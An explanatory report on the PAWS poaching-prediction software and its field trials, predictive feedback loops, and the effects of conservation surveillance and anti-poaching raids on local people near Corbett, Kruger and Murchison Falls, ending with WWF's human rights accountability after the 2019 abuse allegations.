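Xu and colleagues report that accounting for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. They calculated this number rather than measuring it in the field. They compared plans made with and without the uncertainty penalty, and scored both with the formula that includes the penalty. This favors the plans made with the penalty, because they were designed to do well on that formula.

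Planning routes that rangers could walk proved difficult. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues report in *PAWS* that in a first test in Uganda in 2014 the software sent rangers across a body of water, and in Malaysia it sent them up slopes too steep to climb. They rebuilt the planner around a virtual street map of ridgelines, streams and river banks, which animals, poachers and rangers all prefer. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that rangers in Srepok still rarely kept to a single path, because they followed clues such as trampled grass. The developers released the risk maps first and held back the route planner.

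### The game between rangers and poachers

A risk map is reliable only if poachers keep behaving as they did before, but they may notice where rangers patrol and move elsewhere. PAWS grew out of research on this problem in other kinds of security, where similar software already scheduled patrols at airports and ports and on metro trains. Researchers call the conservation versions of the problem green security games.

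The basic model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The rangers commit to a set of probabilities for where they will patrol on any day. The poacher learns these probabilities by watching, but can't know where the rangers will be today.

Suppose a park has one patrol team and two sites. A poacher gains 10 from a trip to the richer site and 4 from a trip to the poorer one, but nothing if the team is there. If the team spends a share c of its patrols at the richer site and the rest at the poorer one, the poacher's expected gain is 10(1 − c) at the richer site and 4c at the poorer one.

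| Share of patrols at the richer site | Poacher expects at the richer site | Poacher expects at the poorer site | Poacher's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The rangers do best when both sites are equally attractive to the poacher. Setting 10(1 − c) = 4c gives c = 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71. If they guard the richer site more than this, the poacher goes to the other one. They also have to choose the days at random, because a poacher could learn a fixed timetable and always pick the empty site.

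The best plan can leave some land without any patrols. If the park had a third site worth 2, the rangers should ignore it, since the poacher can already expect 2.9 elsewhere. This is sensible as long as the values are right. If the third site is really worth 5 but nobody has counted the animals there, the plan leaves it open to any poacher who knows its real value.

Real poachers don't calculate expected values, so Fang and colleagues use a model in which a poacher is more likely to choose an attractive site but sometimes chooses a worse one. A site's attractiveness depends on how often rangers are there, the reward and the penalty, with weights that researchers can estimate from data. The values of the sites are also uncertain, so the software assigns each a range and searches for the plan with the least regret, meaning the gap between the plan's result and the best result the rangers could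 have had.

Xu and colleagues describe a simpler version of the game. An imaginary poacher in each cell either sets snares or doesn't, with a probability that the model learns from past records. The rangers score a point for every attack they detect but get no credit for deterrence, so a patrol that frightened every poacher away would score zero.

### Field tests in Queen Elizabeth

The first trial of the predictions, in Queen Elizabeth, lasted a month. Rangers went to two areas they seldom patrolled but the model had marked as hotspots, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of the project. They found more signs of poaching than the historical average, but Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the trial had no control group.

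Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, ran a better test in the same park over five months. They chose 27 areas of nine square kilometres, all within 5 kilometres of a patrol post. The model rated 5 as high risk and 22 as low risk, and the researchers did not tell the rangers which were which. Rangers found snaring 15 times in 130 kilometres of walking in the high-risk areas, and 4 times in 322 kilometres in the low-risk areas. The rates were 0.12 and 0.01 finds per kilometre, a ratio of about nine before rounding. The park's average in the same months a year earlier was 0.04.

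The result is weaker than the ratio suggests. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any finds, and the published mean and standard deviation (3 and 5.2) imply that one area had 12 of the experiment's 19 finds and the other had 3. The model may have identified the first area for good reasons, but one success is weak evidence that it can do so regularly.

### Field tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok

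Xu and colleagues then ran four trials in two more parks, with high-, medium- and low-risk groups. They again hid the risk ratings, and they chose places rangers had rarely patrolled so that the model could not succeed just by repeating old patrol habits. The table shows the share of patrolled cells in which rangers found poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
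| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |

The risk groups ranked in the predicted order in every trial, and the differences are statistically significant in both parks. But in Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk cell, compared with 2.1 in each medium-risk cell and 2.5 in each low-risk one. For every 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. This measure somewhat understates poaching in the high-risk group, because each cell counts only once however many snares it contains. Still, some of the model's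 apparent success in Murchison Falls must come from the extra searching.

Xu and colleagues interpret the extra effort as a sign that the rangers already had a good idea of which places were risky. This is probably true, and it supports the model's ratings. But none of these trials tested how much the model adds to what rangers know.

The Srepok trials are the strongest evidence for PAWS. Rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups and found no poaching in the low-risk cells in either trial. The model also had far fewer past finds to learn from there than in Uganda.

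### What finding more snares proves

Rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in Srepok in the first month of the trial, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. Tambe told Mongabay that rangers in Cambodia had reported finding 5 to 20 times more snares with PAWS than without it, a larger increase than the published monthly figures support.

The design of the trial makes it difficult to credit the predictions. The researchers sent rangers to high, medium and low-risk blocks without telling them which was which, so the rangers were not following a risk map. All the blocks were in places with little past patrolling, where snares could have accumulated for a long time. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but the trial's total over two months was only 19, so many of the finds seem to have come from outside the test blocks. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016.

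A high count is ambiguous, because rangers may be looking in better places or poachers may be setting more snares. A successful patrol programme should eventually leave fewer snares to find. Removing snares is still worthwhile, because some of those 1,000 would have killed an animal. But Xu and colleagues overstate the benefit when they equate each snare with one animal potentially saved, because many snares never catch anything.

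The trials show that PAWS can rank places by the chance that rangers will find snares there, at least over a few months, but not that wildlife did better. Lily Xu, who led the work at Harvard, told Mongabay that patrols deter poachers from the places rangers visit but can push them into neighbouring ones. Xu suggested that this may be worth accepting if the protected places have more animals.

A convincing trial would randomly assign patrols to be planned either with the software's predictions or by experienced rangers alone, and would count animals as well as snares. Laure Joanny, who studies conservation technology at the University of Sheffield, worries that managers who regard software as more objective than rangers may put money and training into it at the expense of other work, and that rangers may take this as a lack of confidence in them.

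### Newer models

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to PAWS from Tambe's group at Harvard. The new system separates whether there is poaching in a cell from whether a given patrol would find it, two questions that earlier versions largely combined. A simple linear model first estimates the risk in each cell. A neural network then adjusts the whole map to account for neighbouring cells, because patrols in one cell can move poachers into the next.

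The improvement was modest. Kong and colleagues scored each model by roughly the average share of flagged cells where rangers found poaching. The new model scored 0.41 in Murchison Falls, compared with 0.38 for the best alternative, and 0.21 in Queen Elizabeth, compared with 0.19 for logistic regression, the best alternative there. Logistic regression predates modern AI by decades, yet it often beat the other neural networks. The researchers put this down to small and noisy data, which more computing power can't fix.

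These results come from old records, the latest from 2021. The group plans trials in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park that keep patrol effort similar across the risk groups, which would remove the main weakness of the earlier Murchison test. If the trials go well, the group intends to add the model to SMART and compare the model's recommendations with rangers' intuition.

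*Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024) divides a tiger reserve in northeast China into 21 regions and calculates how to divide patrols between rangers and villagers when one ranger costs as much as three villagers. Its most useful idea may be a planned competition in which people search for poaching tools whose locations the organisers already know. This would directly measure how much a patrol misses, which researchers otherwise have to infer for every model of this kind.

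Computer scientists also continue to study green security games. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) builds one from tracking data on collared elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, but simulates the poachers and patrols.

### How many parks use it

PAWS is available to far more parks than probably use it. Its developers planned to reach 800 parks through SMART. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries use SMART, but that figure covers sites that record patrols, whether or not they use predictions. Version 7 of SMART included PAWS as a beta, an unfinished release for testing.

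One of those tests was in Belize's Rio Bravo reserve. According to SMART's account of the visit, rangers already knew some of the predicted high-risk areas well, and the main threats there were illegal logging and hunting with guns. Earlier trials had shown that PAWS could predict snares, so the developers faced new problems.

Many parks lack the staff to use the data they already have. Rony García, who works for the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala, told Mongabay that everyone had collected a lot of data but "very few people are really analyzing what is happening there".

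SMART is now merging with EarthRanger. WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025) says the two together serve more than 2,000 protected areas. The developers expected to begin releasing the combined product before the end of 2026 and will eventually phase out SMART. A single system with live data would make it easier to offer predictions to many parks at once, but any errors in those predictions would also affect more parks.

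### The feedback loop

PAWS learns from the results of past patrols and helps decide where the next ones go. Suppose two areas have the same number of snares, but a park sends 60% of its patrols to the first and 40% to the second. If rangers find snares in proportion to the time they spend looking, 60% of the recorded snares will come from the first area.

If a manager divides the next season's patrols in proportion to these raw finds, the split will be 60% and 40% again, and the new records will match the old ones. The original split may only reflect where someone built a road, but each season's records will seem to confirm it. The error is worse if the manager sends every patrol to the first area because it has the most finds, since the new records will then contain no evidence of the snares in the second.

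The manager could make either mistake with a paper map. Software can repeat it faster and make it look more scientific.

Researchers know this problem from predictive policing, in which software directs police to places with a high predicted crime rate. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyse it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn of red and black balls that represent two neighbourhoods. Each day a police officer draws a ball to decide where to go and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

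When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start, so the system never learns that their crime rates are equal. When an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols. Adding crimes reported by residents to the data reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

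Parks probably fit the worst version of this model better than cities do. Burglary victims usually call the police, but most of a strict reserve has no residents who could report a snare, so nearly all the records come from patrols.

The anthropologist James Stinson, who studies SMART in Belize, sees the software as part of predictive policing's move into conservation. Interviewed by Smith in *Predictive Policing, Environmental Governance, and the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool*, he points to research on cities where biased algorithms led to racial profiling. Parks face a similar risk, because if rangers have always searched hardest near one village, the raw records will make that village look like the source of the poaching.

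### How far PAWS corrects for patrol effort

Ensign and colleagues' solution is to give each find less weight the more often police visit the place where they made it. In the park example, dividing finds by patrols gives one find per patrol in both the first area (60 ÷ 60) and the second (40 ÷ 40), so the manager would correctly treat them as equal. The method assumes that an hour of patrolling is equally productive everywhere. It also needs some patrols in both areas, because it can't estimate a rate for an area with none.

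PAWS can do something similar by predicting what rangers would find if they patrolled every cell equally, so a cell does not seem riskier just because they used to go there more. In the 60/40 example, this should remove most of the error. There is some evidence that it works in practice, since the model gave a low risk to parts of northwest Murchison Falls that rangers had patrolled heavily. Also, when Kong and colleagues removed the part of their newer model that accounts for detection, its average score in Murchison Falls fell from 0.41 to 0.30.

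The correction depends on an accurate record of effort. SMART typically logged a ranger's position every half hour, so the software has to estimate the route in between, and it can't distinguish a careful search from a rest. A ranger following a tip-off will also find more per kilometre than one on a routine patrol. Leaving out empty records from short patrols while keeping all the finds could even overcorrect, making rarely visited places look riskier than they are.

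Testing the correction on old records is difficult because those records contain only what rangers found. A model that misses the same poaching the rangers missed can still score well. The field trials in rarely patrolled places, especially those in Srepok, are much better evidence, but they covered only a small part of each park.

The route planner can also undo some of what the model corrects. When β is above zero, it sends fewer patrols to uncertain cells, which are uncertain mainly because rangers have rarely visited them, so the lack of data persists. Xu and colleagues chose this cautious setting because rangers want patrols that are likely to find snares, but they note that managers could use the same uncertainty map to send patrols where data is missing.

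Fang and colleagues had already built an option like this for Malaysia, letting a planner reserve a share of patrols for new areas. These patrols take more effort because rangers have to find water and a way around obstacles. Rangers found 1.09 signs of human activity per kilometre on about 20 kilometres of routes through places they had never visited, compared with 0.86 across all the PAWS patrols there.

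## What surveillance and raids do to local people

Equipment that parks bought to watch animals and catch poachers also affects people who have harmed no wildlife. Cameras can photograph people by accident, and park staff can deliberately point cameras or drones at people doing something minor or legal. Parks can also pass their records to the police, who may use them for matters unrelated to wildlife. Raids on homes do far more harm. Security forces could carry them out without any of this technology, although residents near Kruger say helicopters often came before the raids.

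### People in front of wildlife cameras

Conservationists call accidental camera-trap pictures of people "human bycatch", after the unwanted species caught in fishing nets. To find out how common these pictures are, Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018), in *Human Bycatch*, emailed a questionnaire to 973 researchers who had published camera-trap studies, asking about their most recent projects. The 235 who answered had worked in 65 countries between them.

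| What researchers said about their latest camera-trap project | Share |
|---|---|
| They set out to photograph people | 8.1% |
| The cameras photographed at least one person | 90.1% |
| People appeared in a tenth or more of the pictures | 22.9% |
| The cameras recorded something the researchers judged illegal | 50.7% |
| The cameras recorded something private | 34.1% |
| The researchers made use of pictures of illegal activity | 44.3% |
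| They had a procedure for handling pictures of people | 26.6% |

Most of these researchers were ecologists counting animals, but the number of projects that used pictures of apparent offences was more than five times the number that had planned to photograph people. Projects often used the pictures to show managers where illegal activity was concentrated. A few (7.7%) used them in ways meant to protect the people pictured or the project, for example by reporting an offence only after the project had ended.

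Only about a quarter of the authors replied, and those who had run into trouble with local people may have been more willing to answer. The survey left out rangers and park managers, who have more reason than ecologists to look for people. The researchers also judged for themselves what counted as "illegal".

Sandbrook and his co-authors then searched 1,265 published camera-trap papers for discussion of these issues. They found 83 that mentioned camera theft and two that mentioned the privacy of people in front of the cameras.

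### Women in the Corbett forest

The most detailed study of people living with this equipment comes from Corbett Tiger Reserve in Uttarakhand, northern India. Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, spent 14 months in the villages around the reserve in 2018 and 2019 and interviewed about 270 people. In 2024, Simlai and Chris Sandbrook published the findings about women as *The Gendered Forest*.

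Women from these villages may enter some of the outer forest to gather firewood, grass and other plants, according to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024). They also go there to get away from men, in an area where alcoholism and domestic violence are common. In the forest they can talk about sex or their in-laws, smoke, and sometimes drink.

In 2017 a camera trap photographed an autistic woman from a marginalised caste while she was relieving herself. eNCA's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* reports that young men with temporary jobs as forest workers shared the picture on local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. People from her village then smashed and burned every camera trap they could find. The camera took the picture by accident, but the men had access to it and chose to share it. Simlai told Mongabay India that even the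 lowest-ranking forest staff in India can see camera-trap pictures, and that most of these staff are on good terms with men in the villages.

Simlai reports that on several occasions rangers deliberately flew drones low over women who were gathering forest products, which the women had a legal right to do. The women dropped their firewood and ran for cover. Caste seems to have affected who could object. In The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*, Simlai says that drone teams asked the headman's permission before flying over villages dominated by upper castes or landowners, but asked nobody in villages where everyone was Dalit, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

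Many women changed how they behaved in the forest. They used to sing loudly as they worked, partly so that tigers and elephants would hear them coming. Near the cameras they now sing quietly or not at all, because they don't know who might be watching or listening. An outside researcher told Science Media Centre Spain's *Wildlife surveillance technology used to observe women without their consent* (2024) that some of the songs complain about injustices, which gave women another reason to worry about being recorded. Some women avoid the cameras by taking unfamiliar routes deeper into the forest. In 2024 a tiger killed a woman who had told Simlai in 2019 that fear of the cameras had pushed her into places she didn't know.

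### How far the interviews can be trusted

Simlai's evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. Interviews are the best way to learn about women's fear of the cameras and how they respond to it. The sharing of the photograph and the burning of the cameras were public events, so other villagers could easily have contradicted a false account of them over 14 months.

The drone flights are harder to judge. A woman can reliably report that a drone hovered over her and that she ran, but not what the pilot intended. A pilot following a tiger towards a village might pass over people gathering wood, though repeated low flights over women make that explanation less likely. The drones' flight logs and video, if the forest department kept them, could help establish what the pilots were doing.

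The interviews also can't show how common any of this is. An ethnographer gets to know people over months and follows up what they mention, so the 270 are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate what share of women now take other routes. The interviews can't show that quieter singing has led to more tiger attacks either, because that would require records of attacks before and after the cameras arrived, as well as the number of tigers and the time women spent in the forest. The woman's death in 2024 fits what she had said five years earlier, but she might also have met a tiger on her usual path.

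Simlai thinks that much of the press coverage was exaggerated. Some headlines implied that the state had ordered cameras and drones to be used to spy on villagers, but the paper never used the word "spy". Simlai considers these technologies very useful for conservation and wants rules for them rather than a ban.

### The forest department's response

Saket Badola, Corbett's field director, told The Independent that the allegations were "absurd". He said the cameras were there to monitor wildlife and reduce conflict between animals and people, and that staff used drones mainly for rescues and tracking animals near villages. According to Badola, villagers had made no such complaint since the reserve began using camera traps in 2006.

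Villagers burned the cameras in 2017, so somebody in the department presumably knew they were angry, even if no one had filed a complaint. Simlai told Mongabay India that a woman might not complain because the department regards some Dalit and tribal villages as illegal encroachments, and staff would first ask a woman from one of them what she was doing in the forest.

Another official, the chief conservator R.K. Mishra, reacted similarly. In The Free Press Journal's *Uttrakhand*, he said that people were not allowed to enter the areas in question and that the department was investigating how the women got there. Mishra and Simlai may be talking about different places, since rangers put cameras both in the core of the reserve and in the buffer areas that the women use.

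Mishra also accused Simlai of breaking a research agreement by not sharing sensitive findings with the department. Simlai replied that the agreement covered a separate study of forest staff, and that interviewing villagers outside the reserve required no permission. Their dispute over the agreement has no bearing on whether rangers flew drones at women.

The department opened an inquiry but put Badola in charge of it. Two years later, no results appear to be public. Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve, was more receptive. He doubted that anyone had ever set up a camera to restrict people's movements, but he accepted that staff could always misuse the pictures and urged officials to look into the findings.

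### From the park to the police

At Corbett, a ranger also told the researchers that after a camera trap photographed a couple engaged in "romance" in the forest, "we immediately reported it to the police". This is better evidence than a villager's suspicion, because the ranger was describing the staff's own conduct and apparently saw nothing wrong with it. The couple's behaviour had no connection with tigers or poaching, so this is a clear case of function creep, in which rangers used a wildlife camera to police people's private lives.

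The magazine ZAM reports that Ugandan prosecutors in wildlife cases use location data from EarthRanger, the live mapping platform, to show that a suspect was at the scene on the date in the charge sheet. Prosecutors have brought more than 2,500 cases against alleged poachers since May 2017 and won at least 600 convictions. This use of the data is close to the platform's stated purpose, so it is hardly function creep. But EarthRanger mostly tracks rangers, vehicles and collared animals, so the coordinates presumably show where the patrol was, and the court still has to rely on the rangers' word that the suspect was there too.

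Such records could also help the accused. In December 2025 rangers arrested Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old who was grazing cattle near Murchison Falls National Park. They said he had entered the park, but he says the cattle were on family land and that the rangers beat him. A court later released him for lack of evidence. An accurate record of the patrol's position might have settled where the arrest took place much sooner, if the defence had been able to see it.

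The Uganda Wildlife Authority's spokesman told ZAM that its staff keep to the park and that spying on communities is not their job. The head of its prosecution unit said that when devices do capture information outside the park, staff treat it as confidential. The equipment therefore sometimes records people outside the park.

### Raids in Justicia and Huntingdon

The geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau (2022) surveyed residents of Justicia and Huntingdon, villages beside Kruger, about militarized conservation. Schramski and colleagues report that 88.7% of respondents in Justicia and 98.7% in Huntingdon said they had experienced armed raids in which security personnel ransacked homes for animal parts. Between 95.4% and 100% said that security forces beat or tortured people suspected of poaching. Residents described helicopters flying so low that they shook the roofs and woke children, followed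 by men kicking in doors. Some said that interrogators had tied an elastic band around suspects' genitals.

Mashau chose the respondents by systematic random sampling, which usually means starting at a random house and then calling at, for example, every fifth or tenth one. This prevents a researcher from seeking out only the people with the worst stories. An interviewer went through the questionnaire with each person. The sample must have included at least 75 respondents, since a smaller one could not produce a figure of 98.7%.

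However, random sampling doesn't make every answer equally reliable. People know whether armed men searched their own house, though some respondents may have counted a raid next door. They are less likely to have seen an interrogation. If security forces badly beat one man, everyone in the village may sincerely say that suspects get beaten. All the respondents in Huntingdon said that suspected poachers are killed inside the park, but few of them can have witnessed this. The figures on torture and killing are therefore better evidence of what residents believe than of how often these things happen. Some of the events were also up to ten years old when the study appeared, so the percentages don't describe the villages today.

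A separate study near Kruger, Hübschle's *Creating Partnerships That Reduce the Impacts of the Illegal Wildlife Trade*, supports the main findings. It reports on interviews with 25 people, carried out for the conservation charity WWF South Africa with American aid money. Several had been through roadblocks or house searches by rangers and private anti-poaching units, with no police present or without seeing the required warrant. They described unlawful force, and even torture, when suspects and their relatives were questioned. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common such abuse is, but WWF and the American funder support anti-poaching work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

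SANParks told Schramski and colleagues that it was "not aware of these allegations" and that its jurisdiction ends at the park boundary. It declined to comment on events along the boundary. Jooste, its former anti-poaching commander, said that rangers had instructions never to abuse their authority outside the park.

The reply may be partly right, because residents describe several forces, including soldiers and private units, and a family may not know which one kicked in its door. But SANParks can't treat raids outside the park as entirely the responsibility of others, because by Jooste's own published account, evidence from its investigators helped the police arrest people there.

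South African law allows some searches without a warrant, so some of the raids may have been lawful. Torture never is.

### Residents who feel safer

A community leader near Kruger told Schramski and colleagues that the security had made some residents feel "safer and freer", but complained that suspects were often questioned and released without anyone telling the community what had happened.

One leader's impression is plausible, but it doesn't show how many residents agree. The people Hübschle interviewed worried most about livestock theft, and nearly half considered violence against women a serious threat. Many had to travel to a police station in the nearest town to report a serious crime, and several had given up on the police. Patrols and cameras there might deter cattle thieves as well as poachers.

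Surveillance tools will protect local people from crime only if someone uses them for that purpose. Residents around Kruger have complained that the state investigates wildlife crime while neglecting crimes against them. In an earlier focus group that Hübschle quotes, one participant said, "The rhino has its own doctor, its own policeman, its own helicopter".

At least one woman near Corbett used the cameras to protect herself from her husband. When he beat her, she ran to stand in front of a camera trap, and he did not follow. Simlai found only one such case.

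### Trust and willingness to inform

Villagers often know things that no sensor can detect, such as who has suddenly come into money or has strangers staying with them, so rangers have a practical reason to want the villagers' trust.

Raids give people good reasons not to report poachers. Someone who names a neighbour may expect security forces to search the neighbour's house and beat the family, including relatives who had no part in the poaching. If the informant's name gets out, the village may turn on them. Even cooperating with camera-trap researchers can turn neighbours against someone. One of Sandbrook's respondents said that other ranchers saw those who had agreed to take part as "traitors".

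Little direct evidence shows how many people near these parks would report a poacher, or whether raids have changed that number. Most of the evidence is about attitudes. Only 3 of Hübschle's 25 interviewees thought relations with the protected areas were good. The interviewers tried to avoid the subject of rhino poaching, but poaching or anti-poaching still came up in 77 separate contexts. In *Negotiating the Panoptic Gaze*, the doctoral thesis behind the Corbett study, Simlai concludes that surveillance led to mistrust and made local people think worse of conservation.

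Raids and cameras are only one cause of the poor relations between local people and the parks. Hübschle's interviewees also complained that park jobs went to outsiders, that compensation for damage by wild animals was unfair, and that they could not freely visit family graves inside Kruger. Some of these grievances go back to the evictions that created the park, so relations would probably be poor even without house searches.

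Intelligence work can also continue without much local goodwill. Kruger's investigators identified thousands of people involved in poaching while relations with many villages were bad. Informants may talk for money, because of a grudge or out of fear. Fear is the most worrying motive, because a person under torture may name anyone to make it stop, and the next raid could then be on an innocent family.

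Damage to equipment is easier to observe. In the camera-trap survey, 76.1% of the researchers who responded said that someone had interfered with at least one of their cameras. When asked why, 66.5% guessed that people feared what might happen to the pictures, and 53.9% guessed that people wanted to sell or reuse the cameras. In Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *Negotiating The Gaze*, written during the Corbett fieldwork, Simlai objected that researchers often assume people damage cameras to destroy evidence of a crime, when the causes lie in an area's social and political history.

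Only a minority of researchers had asked for permission to use cameras, and projects that told local residents about them suffered about as much interference as projects that didn't. Sandbrook and his co-authors suggest that people may not have believed what they were told. Researchers may also have tried harder to explain their work where they were already losing cameras, which would hide any benefit.

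In Uganda, the loss of trust may soon make rangers' daily work harder. A councillor near Murchison Falls told ZAM that residents angry about beatings and arrests were threatening to barricade the access roads and stop selling food to wildlife authority staff. A meeting with the authority, the police and the army had changed nothing. The authority says that it needs public support, trains its staff in human rights and invests 20% of park entry fees in communities.

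The Black Mambas, the anti-poaching unit whose control room logs number plates next to Kruger, have 36 rangers, all women, who patrol unarmed to build trust with local communities, according to Daily Maverick. It also reports that their work has been credited with reducing snaring and poaching. Patrolling without guns may reassure people who fear a raid, but it doesn't address drivers' worries about where the records of their journeys will end up.

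## Who holds rangers and their data to account

People whom rangers have mistreated, or whose movements a park has recorded, can in theory rely on several outside checks. Donors can attach conditions to their money, and charities can run complaints procedures and commission reviews. Parliaments can hold inquiries, courts can order a remedy, and data protection law limits what a park may do with its records. In the best-documented cases these checks were slow, and most had little effect until campaigners, journalists or members of parliament publicized the abuse. The people running the checks often had no power over the rangers, or depended on the goodwill of a government that did.

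### What WWF knew

In March 2019 the Kathmandu Post and the American site BuzzFeed News began publishing allegations that rangers and soldiers had murdered, raped and tortured people around parks in Africa and Asia. Governments employed these guards, but the conservation charity WWF gave them equipment, training and, in some countries, salaries or bonuses. BuzzFeed News reported in *WWF's Secret War* that investigators commissioned by WWF had warned it of abuses in 2015.

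WWF appointed a panel of three experts, chaired by Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The panel's report, *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation* (Pillay, Knox and MacKinnon, 2020), examined WWF's work in six countries. The experts' task was to establish what WWF had known about alleged crimes by guards and how it had responded, so they did not try to determine whether the guards had committed them.

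In Cameroon, WWF staff heard as early as 2008 that guards were beating people. They kept paying bonuses and deciding which patrols to fund, but the office had no action plan for dealing with abuse until 2016. That year Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, filed a formal complaint about WWF's work there. The panel found that until recent years WWF had not done enough to prevent abuse, respond to it and help the victims, though it did not think WWF had to withdraw as soon as it heard an allegation.

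The failure was worse in Salonga, a national park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that WWF has managed jointly with the state parks agency since 2015. WWF appointed the park's director, while the agency commanded the guards. In December 2016 field staff reported allegations of abuse to WWF's senior managers in the country. Three months later the managers decided to investigate, but they never did, apparently because they expected the agency to resist.

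Campaign groups raised detailed allegations in 2018. Two investigations that WWF commissioned the next year gathered widespread allegations of murder, rape and torture by guards and soldiers. WWF drew up an action plan in April 2019, but by July 2020 guards had received only part of the promised human rights training. Military authorities had received some of the cases but had prosecuted nobody. The guards still had no approved code of conduct, and local people had nowhere to complain.

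Pillay and colleagues partly blame a preference for good news. Country offices were reluctant to tell the rest of WWF everything they knew, because it might scare off donors or offend the governments they worked with. This seriously weakens any check that relies on a charity to supervise its own partners, since the staff who hear about abuse first also have to keep working with the agency responsible.

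### Donor conditions

A donor's main power is to stop paying, but the threat is credible only if the donor says in advance what would make it stop. WWF had not done so. None of its agreements with state agencies in the period the panel studied mentioned the agencies' human rights responsibilities. Before 2019, none of the project agreements the panel reviewed between WWF's fundraising offices and its country offices required human rights checks either.

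The governments and international bodies that funded WWF were also slow to react. Some had representatives on the committees that supervised projects, or heard about allegations directly from WWF's local offices. They left the responsibility with those offices, which often had no budget for it.

WWF did use its leverage in Nepal. It suspended money for ranger training and field equipment in Chitwan National Park after the beating and death of a young member of the indigenous Chepang people and the forced removal of Chepang families in July 2020. The suspension was in place by the time the panel reported in November. WWF had been much slower to act in Cameroon, and the obvious difference is that the press and the panel were watching WWF by 2020.

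Conditions on equipment have a similar weakness. Davyth Stewart, a law enforcement consultant, told Ngwenya that donor governments often attach clauses that let them monitor how recipients use it, but that these work only as well as the recipient country's own institutions. A donor that leaves loses even this influence. Since the American aid cuts of 2025, it has also become harder to find out what earlier grants paid for. Schramski and colleagues filed scores of public records requests with the US government, but several went unanswered, especially at USAID, where staff who handled such requests had lost their jobs.

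### A complaints procedure without complaints

In January 2016 WWF launched a complaints procedure that was supposed to cover its whole network. By the end of 2017 it had received no complaints, although staff in at least three countries had heard allegations of abuse. WWF also opened a staff whistleblowing hotline to outsiders in 2017, but people needed a phone or email to use it, and few people near the parks knew it existed. The complaints that did arrive seem to have come from international organisations on local people's behalf.

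Silence is therefore poor evidence that rangers behave well, although Corbett's director treated it that way.

The Human Rights Centre in Bayanga, in the Central African Republic, shows that people will complain if they can do so locally. The centre is independent, though WWF supports it, and it helps people who live around the Dzanga-Sangha protected area. It handled about 40 grievances between April 2016 and December 2019, five of them about guards. It is hard to know how many of those five led to punishment, and guards may have committed far more abuses than were reported. The panel praised the centre as a possible model for other parks, but the centre needs continuing funding, which is a problem for all the local schemes the panel looked at.

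### What WWF changed

WWF began changing its rules within months of the BuzzFeed articles, well before the panel finished. In June 2019 it adopted safeguards that require every office to assess the risks of its work to local people. It later made human rights training compulsory in projects that involve law enforcement, created an ombudsperson's office that reports to its international board, and said it would suspend projects that broke its rules. Butler reports in *WWF rethinks conservation after a crisis of its own making* that WWF also appointed its first Indigenous board member, but that critics say international organisations still control most of the planning.

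The panel had asked for an independent public review of progress by the end of 2022. WWF instead published its own yearly updates, followed by an outside evaluation after the third year. WWF's *Independent evaluation* estimated that WWF had implemented 93% of its commitments by March 2024. By July 2025, WWF claimed to have implemented close to 98% of the panel's recommendations, according to Resilience's *WWF's top leader promises change from fortress style model to people-centered conservation* (2025).

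These percentages measure what WWF did, such as adopting a policy or training its staff, not whether guards beat fewer people. A better measure would be how many complaints each park received, how many were independently investigated, and how many led to a dismissal or trial. WWF says the evaluation found that communities had noticed improvements, which is encouraging but much less precise.

WWF has also described the panel's findings in a way that favours itself. Its *Embedding Human Rights in Conservation* highlights the finding that no staff had directed or taken part in abuses, but Pillay and colleagues point out that nobody had accused staff of this. The same page states that staff acted when people raised concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Salonga investigation never happened.

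Minority Rights Group, which takes legal cases for indigenous peoples, argues in *Violent Conservation* that both the press releases and the panel's own summary obscured how badly WWF had failed. This is a little unfair to the summary, which states directly that WWF did not fulfil its human rights commitments in Salonga.

### African Parks and the Baka

African Parks runs Odzala-Kokoua National Park, in the Republic of the Congo, under an agreement with the government. The Baka, who live by hunting and gathering, used the forest before it became a park and are now allowed to forage only around its edges. Baka people told reporters that guards had beaten, waterboarded and raped them.

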